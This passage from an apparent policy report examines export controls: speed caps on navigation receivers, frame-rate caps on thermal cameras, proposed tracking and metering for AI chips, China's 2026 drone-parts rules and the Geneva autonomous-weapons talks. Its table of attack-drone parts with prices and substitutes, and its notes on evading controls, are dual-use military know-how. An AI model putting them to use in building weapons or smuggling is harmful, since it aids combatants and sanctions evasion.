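The MTCR's partners later removed the altitude threshold and raised the speed threshold. Item 11 of the current MTCR annex lists any receiver designed or modified for use in the air that can supply navigation information at speeds above 600 metres per second, which is about the cruising speed of Concorde and more than twice that of an ordinary airliner. The new wording also covers receivers for missiles that fly very fast at low altitude, which the old thresholds did not. Receivers for civil services are exempt from the annex's entries on decryption and resistance to jamming, but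 not from the speed threshold.

A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres needs a speed of roughly 1,700 metres per second when its engine stops. A capped receiver would stop working at about a third of that speed. For the rest of the burn, the missile would have to rely on its gyroscopes and accelerometers, and export control lists cover the good ones. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour, or 250 metres per second, stays well below the limit, and propeller drones such as the Geran-2 are slower still. The cap therefore does not affect the weapons in which Ukrainian investigators have found so many ordinary parts.

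The maker of a satellite navigation receiver writes the speed cap into its software. Adding it costs almost nothing, because the receiver already calculates its own speed. No agency routinely tests receivers before they go on sale. Makers classify their own products, and officials mostly examine a product when a company asks for a ruling or something has gone wrong. Testing would be easy, since a laboratory simulator can reproduce the signals a receiver would pick up in fast flight.

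The annex is a little inconsistent about whether such a cap should count. Its definition of "capable of" has the same broad meaning as "usable in". Read strictly, that could cover a capped receiver whose electronics would work at higher speeds, though governments don't seem to read it that way. When officials assess the range of a missile or drone under the annex, they must ignore operational restrictions and the reach of the radio link, so a maker can't bring a drone below the 300-kilometre threshold by promising that customers will fly it only 250.

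### Nine frames a second

Thermal cameras that show no more than nine frames a second fall under a lighter rule than faster ones, and for most civilian sales they have needed no licence. At nine frames a second, a new picture arrives every 111 milliseconds. This is how far things move between one picture and the next:

| Movement | 9 frames a second | 30 frames a second | 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
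| Person running at 4 metres per second | 44 cm | 13 cm | 7 cm |
| Car at 60 kilometres per hour | 1.9 m | 56 cm | 28 cm |
| View through a camera turning at 20 degrees per second | 2.2 degrees | 0.7 degrees | 0.3 degrees |

A runner moves about the width of a body between two frames from a slow camera, so someone aiming by the screen aims at a place the runner has already left. Turning the camera makes this worse. With a narrow lens that covers 5.5 degrees, like that of the Chinese handheld device in the 2008 report, the scene would jump by 40 per cent of the picture's width between frames. Automatic steering also works less well, because it can't correct for a movement the camera hasn't yet recorded.

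Capping a thermal camera at nine frames per second makes it poor for tracking moving objects but still good for finding stationary ones. An electrician can use it to find a hot fuse, and a soldier can use it to find a parked truck. This is probably why the Bureau of Industry and Security later found cameras with this cap in foreign military equipment.

When the Bureau relaxed the rules for some faster cameras in 2009, its Federal Register notice also created a new entry, 6D994, for software that could raise the frame rate of slow cameras above nine frames per second. Exporters needed a licence to send this software anywhere but Canada. The Bureau explained that the software could bring cameras already abroad up to the level of those that need a licence. Without the new entry, a company could have shipped a slow camera without a licence and later sent software to speed it up.

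The 2009 entry is the clearest official admission that a piece of software could be the difference between an uncontrolled camera and a controlled one. Like the controls on navigation software, the entry generally could not cover a program written abroad.

The Wassenaar list has a stricter kind of limit for night-vision cameras in cars. It exempts a thermal camera made for a civilian passenger vehicle if the camera works only in that vehicle or an authorised test facility, and has a mechanism that disables it when someone removes it. The camera has to check its surroundings as well as its own output, which makes it the closest of these precedents to a location check on a chip.

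### Cheap, but only as good as the makers

Built-in limits spare honest buyers nearly all the trouble of a licence. A firefighter can buy a slow camera without filling in a form. The limit is in every unit, including resold and stolen ones. Officials also don't have to judge anyone's intentions, which is a considerable advantage given that GAO investigators bought sensitive parts with false papers.

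Users have nevertheless removed some of these limits. The larger weakness is that the limits depend on makers being willing to include them. A company has a good reason to build in a cap if doing so reduces its export paperwork, but not if its government doesn't ask for one. China was outside the MTCR when it built its own navigation satellites and receiver chip industry, and Chinese companies now make thermal detectors too. Once another maker sells a comparable product without the cap, the cap mostly affects customers who were never a concern.

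There is little evidence of how well either limit works, because no one records how many missile designers gave up on using a commercial receiver, and a cap that works leads to no enforcement case.

### What exists for AI chips

Governments have a similar reason to want limits built into AI chips, because these chips, like sensors, reach prohibited buyers through trade. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. The proposed mechanisms are at very different stages of development.

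| Mechanism | What it does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | estimates a chip's country from signal delays | Nvidia software exists |
| Inventory check | confirms on site that chips are where they should be | possible now |
| Provider records | show which customer used how much computing | exist for billing |
| On-chip metering | makes the chip count its own calculations | design |
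| Operating licence | stops the chip unless it holds a valid permit | design |
| Slower links | cut the speed at which chips exchange data | sold from 2022 |
| Fixed partners | allow fast links only within a set group of chips | design |

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals in glass fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply that quickly, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

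The server must also verify that the right chip is replying. Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, which summarises a Reuters report, says that Nvidia's version uses the chips' confidential computing functions. These security features include a way for a chip to prove its identity with a secret key. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which would come first to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the company officially marketed it as a tool for managing large numbers of chips.

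Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that a company runs itself. Nobody combines them across providers either, so a customer can hide the size of a large job by splitting it among several. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one test on ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

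Counting inside the chip would cover private buildings too. Ansari describes three designs:

- Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its calculations and data traffic, and a maker could add a maximum set by a licence. This is the cheapest route and the weakest, because engineers made the counters for finding faults and people can reach them through the chip's control software.
- Thousands of small security blocks could be spread over the chip, each one using up part of an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors would take 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent.
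- A second processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.

None of these meters had a working prototype when Ansari reviewed them in April 2026. The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and that it would take about four more years for enough chips to have it. A company that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Development may go faster, but deployment has to wait for owners to replace their chips.

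Limits on linking chips matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Nvidia sold chips with slower links to stay under the American thresholds of 2022, but the United States stopped using link speed as a test in October 2023. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have since suggested a chip, still at the design stage, that would communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others. A small company could still run models on such a group, but a buyer who collected many groups could not easily join them into one large machine. In return, the chip could escape the strictest licensing, as slow cameras already do.

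### The bill and the software

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, first described to Reuters a plan under which regulators would require location tracking and prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, the bill that followed in May 2025, concentrates on tracking and would make some form of it compulsory.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for exported chips that can reliably show whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a periodic on-site audit, but it would have to use techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, which seems to rule out on-chip metering. Rehman, who has no legal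 training, objects that periodic audits give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, because the text doesn't require surprise visits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his word alone is not conclusive.

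Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. When it announced the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, and that it can track processors for American government audits. A company is unlikely to impose an unworkable tool on its own customers, so tracking chips to the level of a country looks feasible, but this doesn't show whether the software would catch determined smugglers.

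The bill was close to becoming law in early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first signal of support, and Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final wording was still to come.

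### Where chips differ from receivers

Few companies make AI chips, as with satellite receivers, so a small number of makers can put a mechanism into nearly every unit. Unlike gyroscopes and cameras, chips keep needing the maker's software updates, so the maker can still reach them after the sale. Quantity also helps, because a smuggler who wants to train a large model must hide thousands of chips, while a missile needs only one unlocked receiver.

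AI chips differ from sensors and navigation devices in what they can measure. A navigation receiver can measure its own speed and a camera its own frame rate, so each can apply its limit without a network connection. A chip in a data centre cannot determine its own location, so it has to respond to an outside server, and a smuggler will block the response. The maker then has to decide what happens when a chip doesn't respond. If the chip keeps working, the check only produces a list of missing chips to investigate, which is useful but doesn't restrict their use. If the chip stops, a broken connection can shut down a legitimate customer, and the maker can remotely disable every data centre it supplies.

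In August 2025 China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denied it. The accusation suited the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but other countries could also worry about an off switch under foreign control. Buyers have little reason to mind a speed cap on a receiver, because it sends the maker no information about the owner. A location check sends data to the maker's servers, and usage reports would reveal more.

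A speed of 600 metres per second also marks a real boundary, because hardly any civilian aircraft goes that fast. No such figure separates harmless from harmful work on an AI chip, and a location check shows only which country the chip is in. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet, which is why one of the other bills before Congress deals with remote access.

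Ansari argues that on-chip mechanisms don't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as tampering leaves traces, as it does on the seals that international nuclear inspectors use. That is a sensible standard for a data centre whose owner has agreed to inspections, but it doesn't help with a smuggled chip, because no inspector will see it.

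## Can the parts of an autonomous drone be controlled?

Governments can make the parts of an autonomous drone more expensive and slower to arrive, but they can hardly keep an army from getting them, because the same parts go into toys, phones, cars and farm machines. The autonomy comes from software that runs on many kinds of small computers. China, which makes most of the world's cheap drone parts, is now making the largest attempt to control them, and it tightened its export rules on 18 November 2026.

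### Inside a small attack drone

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive and flies for perhaps 10 to 20 minutes. The pilot watches its camera feed through goggles and steers it into the target, so soldiers call it an FPV ("first-person view") drone. An autonomous version can finish the attack without the pilot. It needs an edge computer, a small computer that runs AI software on board without a link to a data centre, and usually a thermal camera for night attacks.

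| Part | Rough price | Main sources | On a control list? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMU chip | $2–10 | Germany, Japan, Switzerland | no | another phone-grade chip |
| Satellite receiver | $10–30 | Switzerland, China | only if it works above 600 metres per second or has an adaptive anti-jam antenna | a camera that matches the ground to a map |
| Daylight camera | $15–40 | China, with Japanese image chips | no | a phone camera module |
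| Thermal camera | $100–600 | China | some cameras and most bare detectors | a daylight camera, by day |
| Autopilot board | $30–100 | China, Ukraine | in China, since November 2026 | a general-purpose board with free software |
| Edge computer | $80–700 | United States, Taiwan, China | no, but sanctions cover Russia and Iran | another small computer |
| Four motors | $40–100 | China | no | locally wound motors with imported magnets |
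| Radio and video link | $50–150 | China | not for so small a drone | a fibre-optic cable |

These are approximate retail prices for hobby-grade parts, and armies that buy in bulk pay less. The IMU usually comes soldered to the autopilot board, so a full set costs between about $325 and $1,700, excluding the frame, battery and explosive. The thermal camera and the edge computer make up more than half of the total at both ends of that range.

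The drone's inertial measurement unit (IMU) falls far short of every export-control threshold. A consumer gyroscope drifts about 200 times more than the MTCR limit allows, and the drone corrects for the drift with satellite fixes or a camera. The finished quadcopter is not covered either, because it flies for less than the 30 minutes at which the Wassenaar entry for drones starts.

Some substitutes work better than the original part. Both armies now fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long. The link cannot be jammed, although the cable adds weight and can snag. The thermal camera is the hardest part to do without, since nothing else at that price finds a person in the dark. It would be the best candidate for export controls if Chinese companies had not learned to make the detectors themselves.

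### Computers in the wreckage

Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia Jetson modules, which are small computers, in several Russian drones. The Lancet, an attack drone that Russia has used since early in the war, carried a Jetson TX2. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a newer drone, the V2U, which Russia was using in the Sumy region. Its computer was a Jetson Orin on a Chinese board, the Leetop A203. The drone had only one satellite navigation receiver and navigated mainly by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The same month Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, reported a Jetson Orin and a thermal camera in a modified Shahed drone.

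Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, so the modules presumably arrived through resellers, as the diodes and timing chips did.

According to the intelligence service, the V2U can search for and select targets on its own. The hardware is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. The same module could hold a target in view after a pilot has chosen it, or only handle navigation. Investigators can identify a chip from its markings, but they need the software to learn what the drone was programmed to decide on its own, and the software may not survive the crash. Ukraine also has an interest in presenting Russian drones as autonomous.

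Recognizing objects in a drone's video takes little computing power. YOLOv8n, a small object-recognition program that anyone can download, needs about 9 billion calculations per picture, or roughly 260 billion a second at 30 pictures a second. The Jetson Orin Nano, a $249 board when Nvidia relaunched it in December 2024, is rated at up to 67 trillion calculations a second, about 250 times what YOLOv8n needs. The Rockchip RK3588, a Chinese chip common on hobbyists' boards, is rated at 6 trillion, more than 20 times what the program needs. Real programs reach only a fraction of a chip's rating, but these margins are large. If Russia lost access to Nvidia's modules, its engineers would have to rewrite some code and give up Nvidia's convenient tools, but they could still build the drone.

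Existing controls on AI chips don't cover chips as weak as the Orin Nano. Under the main American rule of October 2023, a chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and the strictest tier starts at 4,800. The Orin Nano scores at most about 540. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover the chips in many phones and cars.

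Armies on the Ukrainian side want the same edge computers. In July 2025 the American-German software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 kits that let drones follow a target on their own. A control on these computers would therefore have to separate acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones.

### China's Announcement No. 49

On 19 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce, customs administration and military equipment department jointly published new rules for drones and their parts in *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Announcement No. 49 requires an export licence for every item that meets its descriptions, whatever the destination. Most entries have performance thresholds like those on Western lists.

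| Item | Licence needed when | Does it cover an FPV drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | the maker designed it specially for drones | yes |
| Complete drone flown from beyond natural sight | it flies 3 hours or more, or 30 minutes to 3 hours and can cope with gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour | no, the flight is too short |
| Other drones | range is at least 300 kilometres, or it can carry a spray system of more than 80 litres | no |
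| Engine | continuous power is above 16 kilowatts, or jet thrust is at least 400 newtons | no |
| Brushless motor for propellers | at least 48 volts, 3 kilowatts and 3 kilowatts per kilogram, and at most 3,000 turns a minute | no |
| Radio for a listed drone | it radiates at least 1 watt, or one station can control more than 10 aircraft | no, the drone is not listed |
| Know-how for a listed drone | it concerns flight or swarm control, autonomous navigation, collision avoidance or overall design | no, the drone is not listed |

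The autopilot entry has no performance threshold, unlike the Western entries for navigation equipment. It covers both a $30 board for a racing drone and a $10,000 unit for a long-range aircraft, so a buyer cannot avoid it by ordering a part just below a limit. However, it applies only to autopilots that the maker designed specially for drones. An autopilot board consists of a microcontroller, an IMU chip and some connectors. A factory could sell nearly the same board for robots or model boats, and the buyer could load ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. Ukraine's security service reportedly used ArduPilot in the drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025.

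The motor entry works the other way. A motor needs a licence only if it meets all four conditions. The power and speed conditions together imply a turning force of at least about 9.5 newton-metres. A typical FPV motor produces less than one kilowatt at some 20,000 turns a minute, or about 0.4 newton-metres. So the rule covers motors for big, slow propellers, which lift farm sprayers, cargo drones and the heavy bomber drones that Ukraine flies at night. It also covers the electronic speed controllers for those motors, and carbon-fibre propeller blades at least 76 centimetres long from hub to tip.

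The entries for know-how are broader than those for hardware. They cover inertial navigation, matching a camera's view to stored terrain, satellite navigation that resists jamming, and control of drones individually or in swarms. An exporter needs a licence for any of this know-how if it is for developing, producing or using a listed drone. The entries don't cover the same techniques in a quadcopter that flies for 15 minutes. This leaves a large gap, because an engineer who learns terrain matching on a small drone can apply it to a large one.

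One entry sets a performance threshold for something close to AI itself. It concerns technology with which people and unmanned platforms share control over difficult ground where communications are poor. A system is covered if it meets five conditions:

- it compresses images by meaning, discarding at least 75 per cent of the data
- it rebuilds each picture within 150 milliseconds
- it interprets chains of tasks correctly on board at least 70 per cent of the time
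- it answers spoken or written language within one second
- it succeeds in at least 95 per cent of its tasks in unknown surroundings

The announcement prescribes no test for any of these, whereas the Wassenaar entries prescribe one for gyroscope drift. A success rate depends heavily on the tasks chosen, so the same program could score 99 per cent on a flat field and 60 per cent in a ruined town, and its developer would decide which figure to put on the data sheet. Chinese officials have set a numerical threshold for autonomy, which Western lists have mostly avoided, but an exporter could easily stay below it by reporting results from harder tasks.

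### Declaring what is just below the line

Announcement No. 49 also tries to deal with goods that narrowly miss a threshold. If a product's characteristics are "close" to the listed ones, the exporter must give customs the actual figures and write on the declaration that the goods are not controlled. The same rule applies to goods that match the listed figures but have a different use, such as a motor of the right size made for an electric boat. Customs officers can question the figures and hold the shipment until they have an answer.

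The American and European lists contain no general duty to declare products close to a control threshold, so a company with a 390-newton jet engine classifies it as unlisted and ships it. The Chinese rule gives officials a record of who is buying such engines, which would show whether orders moved to just under 400 newtons after the rule took effect. However, the announcement doesn't define "close", so cautious exporters may declare almost everything and overwhelm customs officers. The duty also has little effect on exports of autopilots, which have no threshold to be close to.

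Drones with a flight time between 30 minutes and three hours, many of them ordinary mapping and inspection aircraft, go through a lighter procedure. Before each shipment, the exporter registers the customs code, the quantity and the final user, and receives a certificate. Companies with a working compliance system, an export record and fairly stable customers can also apply for a general licence. The lighter procedure resembles the American arrangement of 2009 for small thermal cameras, except that Chinese exporters report before the sale rather than after it, so officials learn the buyer's name in time to act.

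The three-hour line also relaxes the rules. Wassenaar's entry for drones has nearly the same wording but puts the line at one hour. A drone that flies for two hours but can't cope with strong gusts is on the Wassenaar list and not on China's. (The announcement also gives 50,000 feet as 15,420 metres in its entry for high-altitude engines. The correct figure is 15,240.)

### From 2023 to 2026

China has changed its drone controls about once a year since the war in Ukraine made them important. DJI, the largest drone maker, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, before the Chinese government acted, but resellers kept supplying both armies. In a report for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues suggest that DJI may have wanted to avoid trouble in its main Western markets.

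On 1 September 2023 the government began requiring licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars, lasers and radios. It also imposed temporary controls on some consumer drones, which it planned to keep for two years but dropped after one. On 1 September 2024 it replaced them with a ban on exporting any civilian drone, listed or not, that the exporter knew was for military use, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The 2023 rule already contained the 16-kilowatt limit for engines and the ten-aircraft limit for radios. The 2026 rules extend the controls to motors, speed controllers and autopilots, but make it easier to export many finished drones.

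China's commerce ministry says it adjusted the rules in response to industrial change and what companies reported, and that it opposes illegal, non-peaceful uses of drones, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also promised to approve licence applications that meet the requirements. Qiao-Franco and colleagues think China's wider export control system is mainly meant to deter and coerce other countries in economic conflicts, and that helping Chinese industry is a side benefit. Both explanations fit the drone rules, since a government could use a licence requirement to try to stop a war or to gain leverage over both sides. The Moscow Times noted that the rules took effect on the day Vladimir Putin arrived in Shenzhen for talks with Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

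### What the makers have felt

*The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (Kullab, 2026), an Associated Press report published a few days before Announcement No. 49, gives the best account of how the earlier rules affected Ukraine. Chinese parts kept reaching Ukraine, but they took longer, cost more and often came through middlemen in third countries. The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. Much of that fall is probably due to rerouting, since many parts that customs recorded as Polish or Czech are likely to be Chinese.

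Ukraine now makes some of the drone parts it used to import. Three years ago the drone maker Vyriy bought nearly 90 per cent of its components from China, and its founder says 70 to 80 per cent are now made in Ukraine. Ukrainian factories make motors and autopilots, though from imported magnets, copper and chips. Local production also lets engineers redesign a part in days, while a change can take months through a foreign supply chain.

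However, Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, another large Ukrainian maker, told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut output by a similar share. On a fixed budget, a 60 per cent price rise would reduce the number of drones by only about 38 per cent. If Yakovenko is right, the rest of the loss would have to come from shortages of parts that nobody else can supply in sufficient quantity.

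Thermal cameras are in the clearest shortage. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, which develops drone cameras, says that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and Ukraine needs some 4 million. Even if Ukraine bought all of Europe's output, it would meet 15 per cent of its need. Lenses are also a problem, because many contain germanium, which China has in abundance. European governments seem to accept this dependence on China for now. *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (CNA, 2026) reported in August that Kyiv had secured an EU exemption to buy Chinese drone components.

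The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in October 2023 that the new Chinese rules had also disrupted supplies to Russian makers and caused shortages, including of thermal imagers. But Russia found ways round the rules. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese drone engines were reaching a Russian weapons maker in shipments labelled as industrial cooling equipment. Experts quoted by Kullab think Russia depends on Chinese parts even more than Ukraine does, partly because sanctions have closed other markets to it. Russia does have a political advantage, though. President Zelensky described the Chinese as "slightly on Russia's side" and more willing to help Moscow than Kyiv.

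The same licence requirement can therefore produce different results for the two armies, depending on how officials apply it, and outsiders can't see the decisions. Ukraine has responded by giving China detailed information on the parts it finds and their Chinese makers. After the November rules took effect, Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian sanctions commissioner, welcomed them as a beginning. According to BlackSeaNews' *Китай обмежив експорт компонентів для дронів*, he said they covered the engines in Russia's jet-powered Shaheds but left out several other Chinese parts:

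- anti-jam antennas with Chinese circuit boards, which Russia fits to the Geran-2
- navigation modules
- antennas from the company Harxon
- cameras on stabilised mounts
- servomotors in the Geran-4, which move its control surfaces

The drone uses most of these parts to work out where it is or what is below it. Announcement No. 49 requires a licence for know-how about jam-resistant satellite navigation, but apparently not for the finished antenna. The Wassenaar list covers receivers with adaptive antennas, so the Western rule is stricter here, but it has no effect on a Chinese factory. Jamming is one of Ukraine's cheapest defences against the Geran, so the antenna is arguably more valuable to withhold than the piston engine.

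By early December the rules had been in force for less than three weeks, which is too short to judge their effect. The earliest evidence will probably come from jet engines, because few factories make small turbojets of 400 newtons or more, and a shortage would soon reduce the number of jet-powered drones that Ukraine counts in Russian attacks.

### Canada's camera turrets

An earlier denial concerned a part that looked much easier to control. Baykar's TB2, a Turkish propeller-driven attack drone with a 12-metre wingspan, carried a camera turret made in Ontario by L3Harris Wescam. The turret combines daylight and thermal cameras with a laser that the operator holds on the target to guide a bomb. Such turrets were expensive, a handful of companies worldwide made them, and exporting this one required a Canadian permit.

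Canada restricted arms exports to Turkey after the Turkish offensive in Syria in October 2019, but made an exception for turrets in 2020. In late September 2020 war broke out between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Azerbaijan's TB2s destroyed many Armenian vehicles. Canada suspended the permits on 5 October. On 12 April 2021 it cancelled 29 of them, after an investigation found that Azerbaijan had used Canadian technology in the war, contrary to Turkey's assurances about end use.

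The suspension came too late to influence the fighting, which ended on 10 November 2020. Turrets that Canada had already delivered kept working. In early November, about a month after the suspension, a TB2 fired a guided weapon using a turret from the Turkish company Aselsan. Aselsan had already been developing the turret for years, but the suspension gave Baykar a pressing reason to adopt it. Reports at the time described the Turkish turret as heavier than the Canadian one, but this doesn't seem to have bothered buyers much. Poland ordered 24 TB2s in May 2021, and by 2024 Baykar had sold the drone to about thirty countries.

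Turkey still wanted the Canadian turret. Canada agreed to reopen talks about the permits in July 2023, when Turkey dropped its objection to Sweden joining NATO, and lifted the restrictions in January 2024, after the Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership. Canada now reviews applications case by case, with Turkish assurances about re-export outside NATO. Governments seldom bargain for parts they can replace without loss, so the Canadian turret was probably still better, or at least useful for some customers.

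The denial did not stop the TB2, and it gave Aselsan a captive customer, much as American licences had sent camera buyers to France. Canada did get a concession for lifting it, but the concession was Turkey's approval of Sweden's NATO membership. The result is discouraging for controls on FPV parts, because a country with Turkey's industrial strength replaced a specialised turret within months, and every part in the table above is easier to replace.

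### Could a treaty reach the parts?

Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would like to restrict the weapons' parts too. Their model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons, lists the chemicals states could use to make them, and requires companies to declare those chemicals and admit inspectors. A similar treaty could list edge computers, thermal cameras and autopilots, and require their makers to check anyone who orders thousands of them. These rules would apply earlier than rules on use, which bind a commander only at the moment of attack, and they would fall on companies that have something to lose rather than on armed groups that may ignore them.

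Drone parts are harder to control than some nerve gas precursors, because those precursors have hardly any other use and a thermal camera has many. A control list long enough to be effective would cover parts used in farm drones, warehouse robots and car safety systems. It would also hurt Ukrainian drone makers more than an aggressor with a friendly supplier.

A deeper objection is that inspectors can't tell from the parts whether a weapon is autonomous. Two drones could have identical cameras and computers, but one shows the pilot a box around a tank and waits for a button press, while the other attacks once its program's confidence score is high enough. The difference may be one setting, which a soldier could change in the field. Inspectors could count every computer a factory bought and still not know how many autonomous weapons it had made. Published software makes control even harder,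 because export controls exempt it and anyone can retrain a recognition program on pictures of vehicles.

Supporters can answer that a supply rule can be useful without identifying autonomy. Large swarms need many parts, and the thermal sensor figures suggest that getting enough of them can be difficult. That is a good argument for watching bulk orders of the few parts that are hard to replace. But it supports limiting how many drones of any kind an army can build, which is a different goal from keeping a human in charge of each attack. Such a limit would also need China's agreement.

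### What Geneva decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its five-yearly review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended on the 21st. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort.

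The convention works by consensus, so opponents could block a decision, as Russia can at Wassenaar. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened. Early in the week a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its operative parts were in brackets, which mark disagreement. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 Russia had got both phrases removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but JURIST reports the same outcome.

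An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. The mandate commits the group to producing a text, but any member can block that text in 2028, as Russia blocked a verb in 2026.

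Nothing in the reported mandate concerns parts. The group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives some idea of what the group may write. The version of 18 December 2025 mentions "technological components" only in its description of an autonomous weapon, as a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still fits that description if the operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. Under the draft, states should refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war. That duty applies to the complete weapon, and the draft places no duty on a company that sells cameras or computers.

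The draft's practical measures limit how a weapon is used and how it behaves. They include restrictions on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and a rule that the system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Most of these would have to be written into software or orders. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee, and Løvold calls the report heavily watered down. If the 2028 instrument follows the same lines, exporters of drone parts will still be bound only by their own governments' control lists.

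## How much of this record carries over to AI chips and models?

Controls on AI chips should hold better than controls on sensors did, because the chips are much harder to make than gyroscopes or thermal detectors and a company needs tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. But two problems familiar from sensor controls have already appeared, as makers design chips to fit just under a threshold and traders resell them to forbidden buyers. Model files are much easier to send abroad than any sensor, and the United States deleted its control-list entry for them in November 2026.

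### What the American rules measure

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security put advanced AI chips on the Commerce Control List and required a licence to send them to China. The new entry covered only chips that passed both a computing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Drone computers fall far short of the computing score. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (989 times 16).

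A year later the Bureau dropped the test of link speed and replaced the entry's conditions with two simpler paragraphs, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). These use both the score and performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test covers small chips that score low individually but that a buyer could pack together. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives the score thresholds as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. A chip scoring below 4,800 needs a licence only if it is also dense enough. The 2023 rules also covered sales to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

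In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes its three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners were exempt from licensing. Most other countries faced a cap on how much computing power each company could import, though data centres that the Bureau had approved in advance could import under a general authorisation. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of refusal. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

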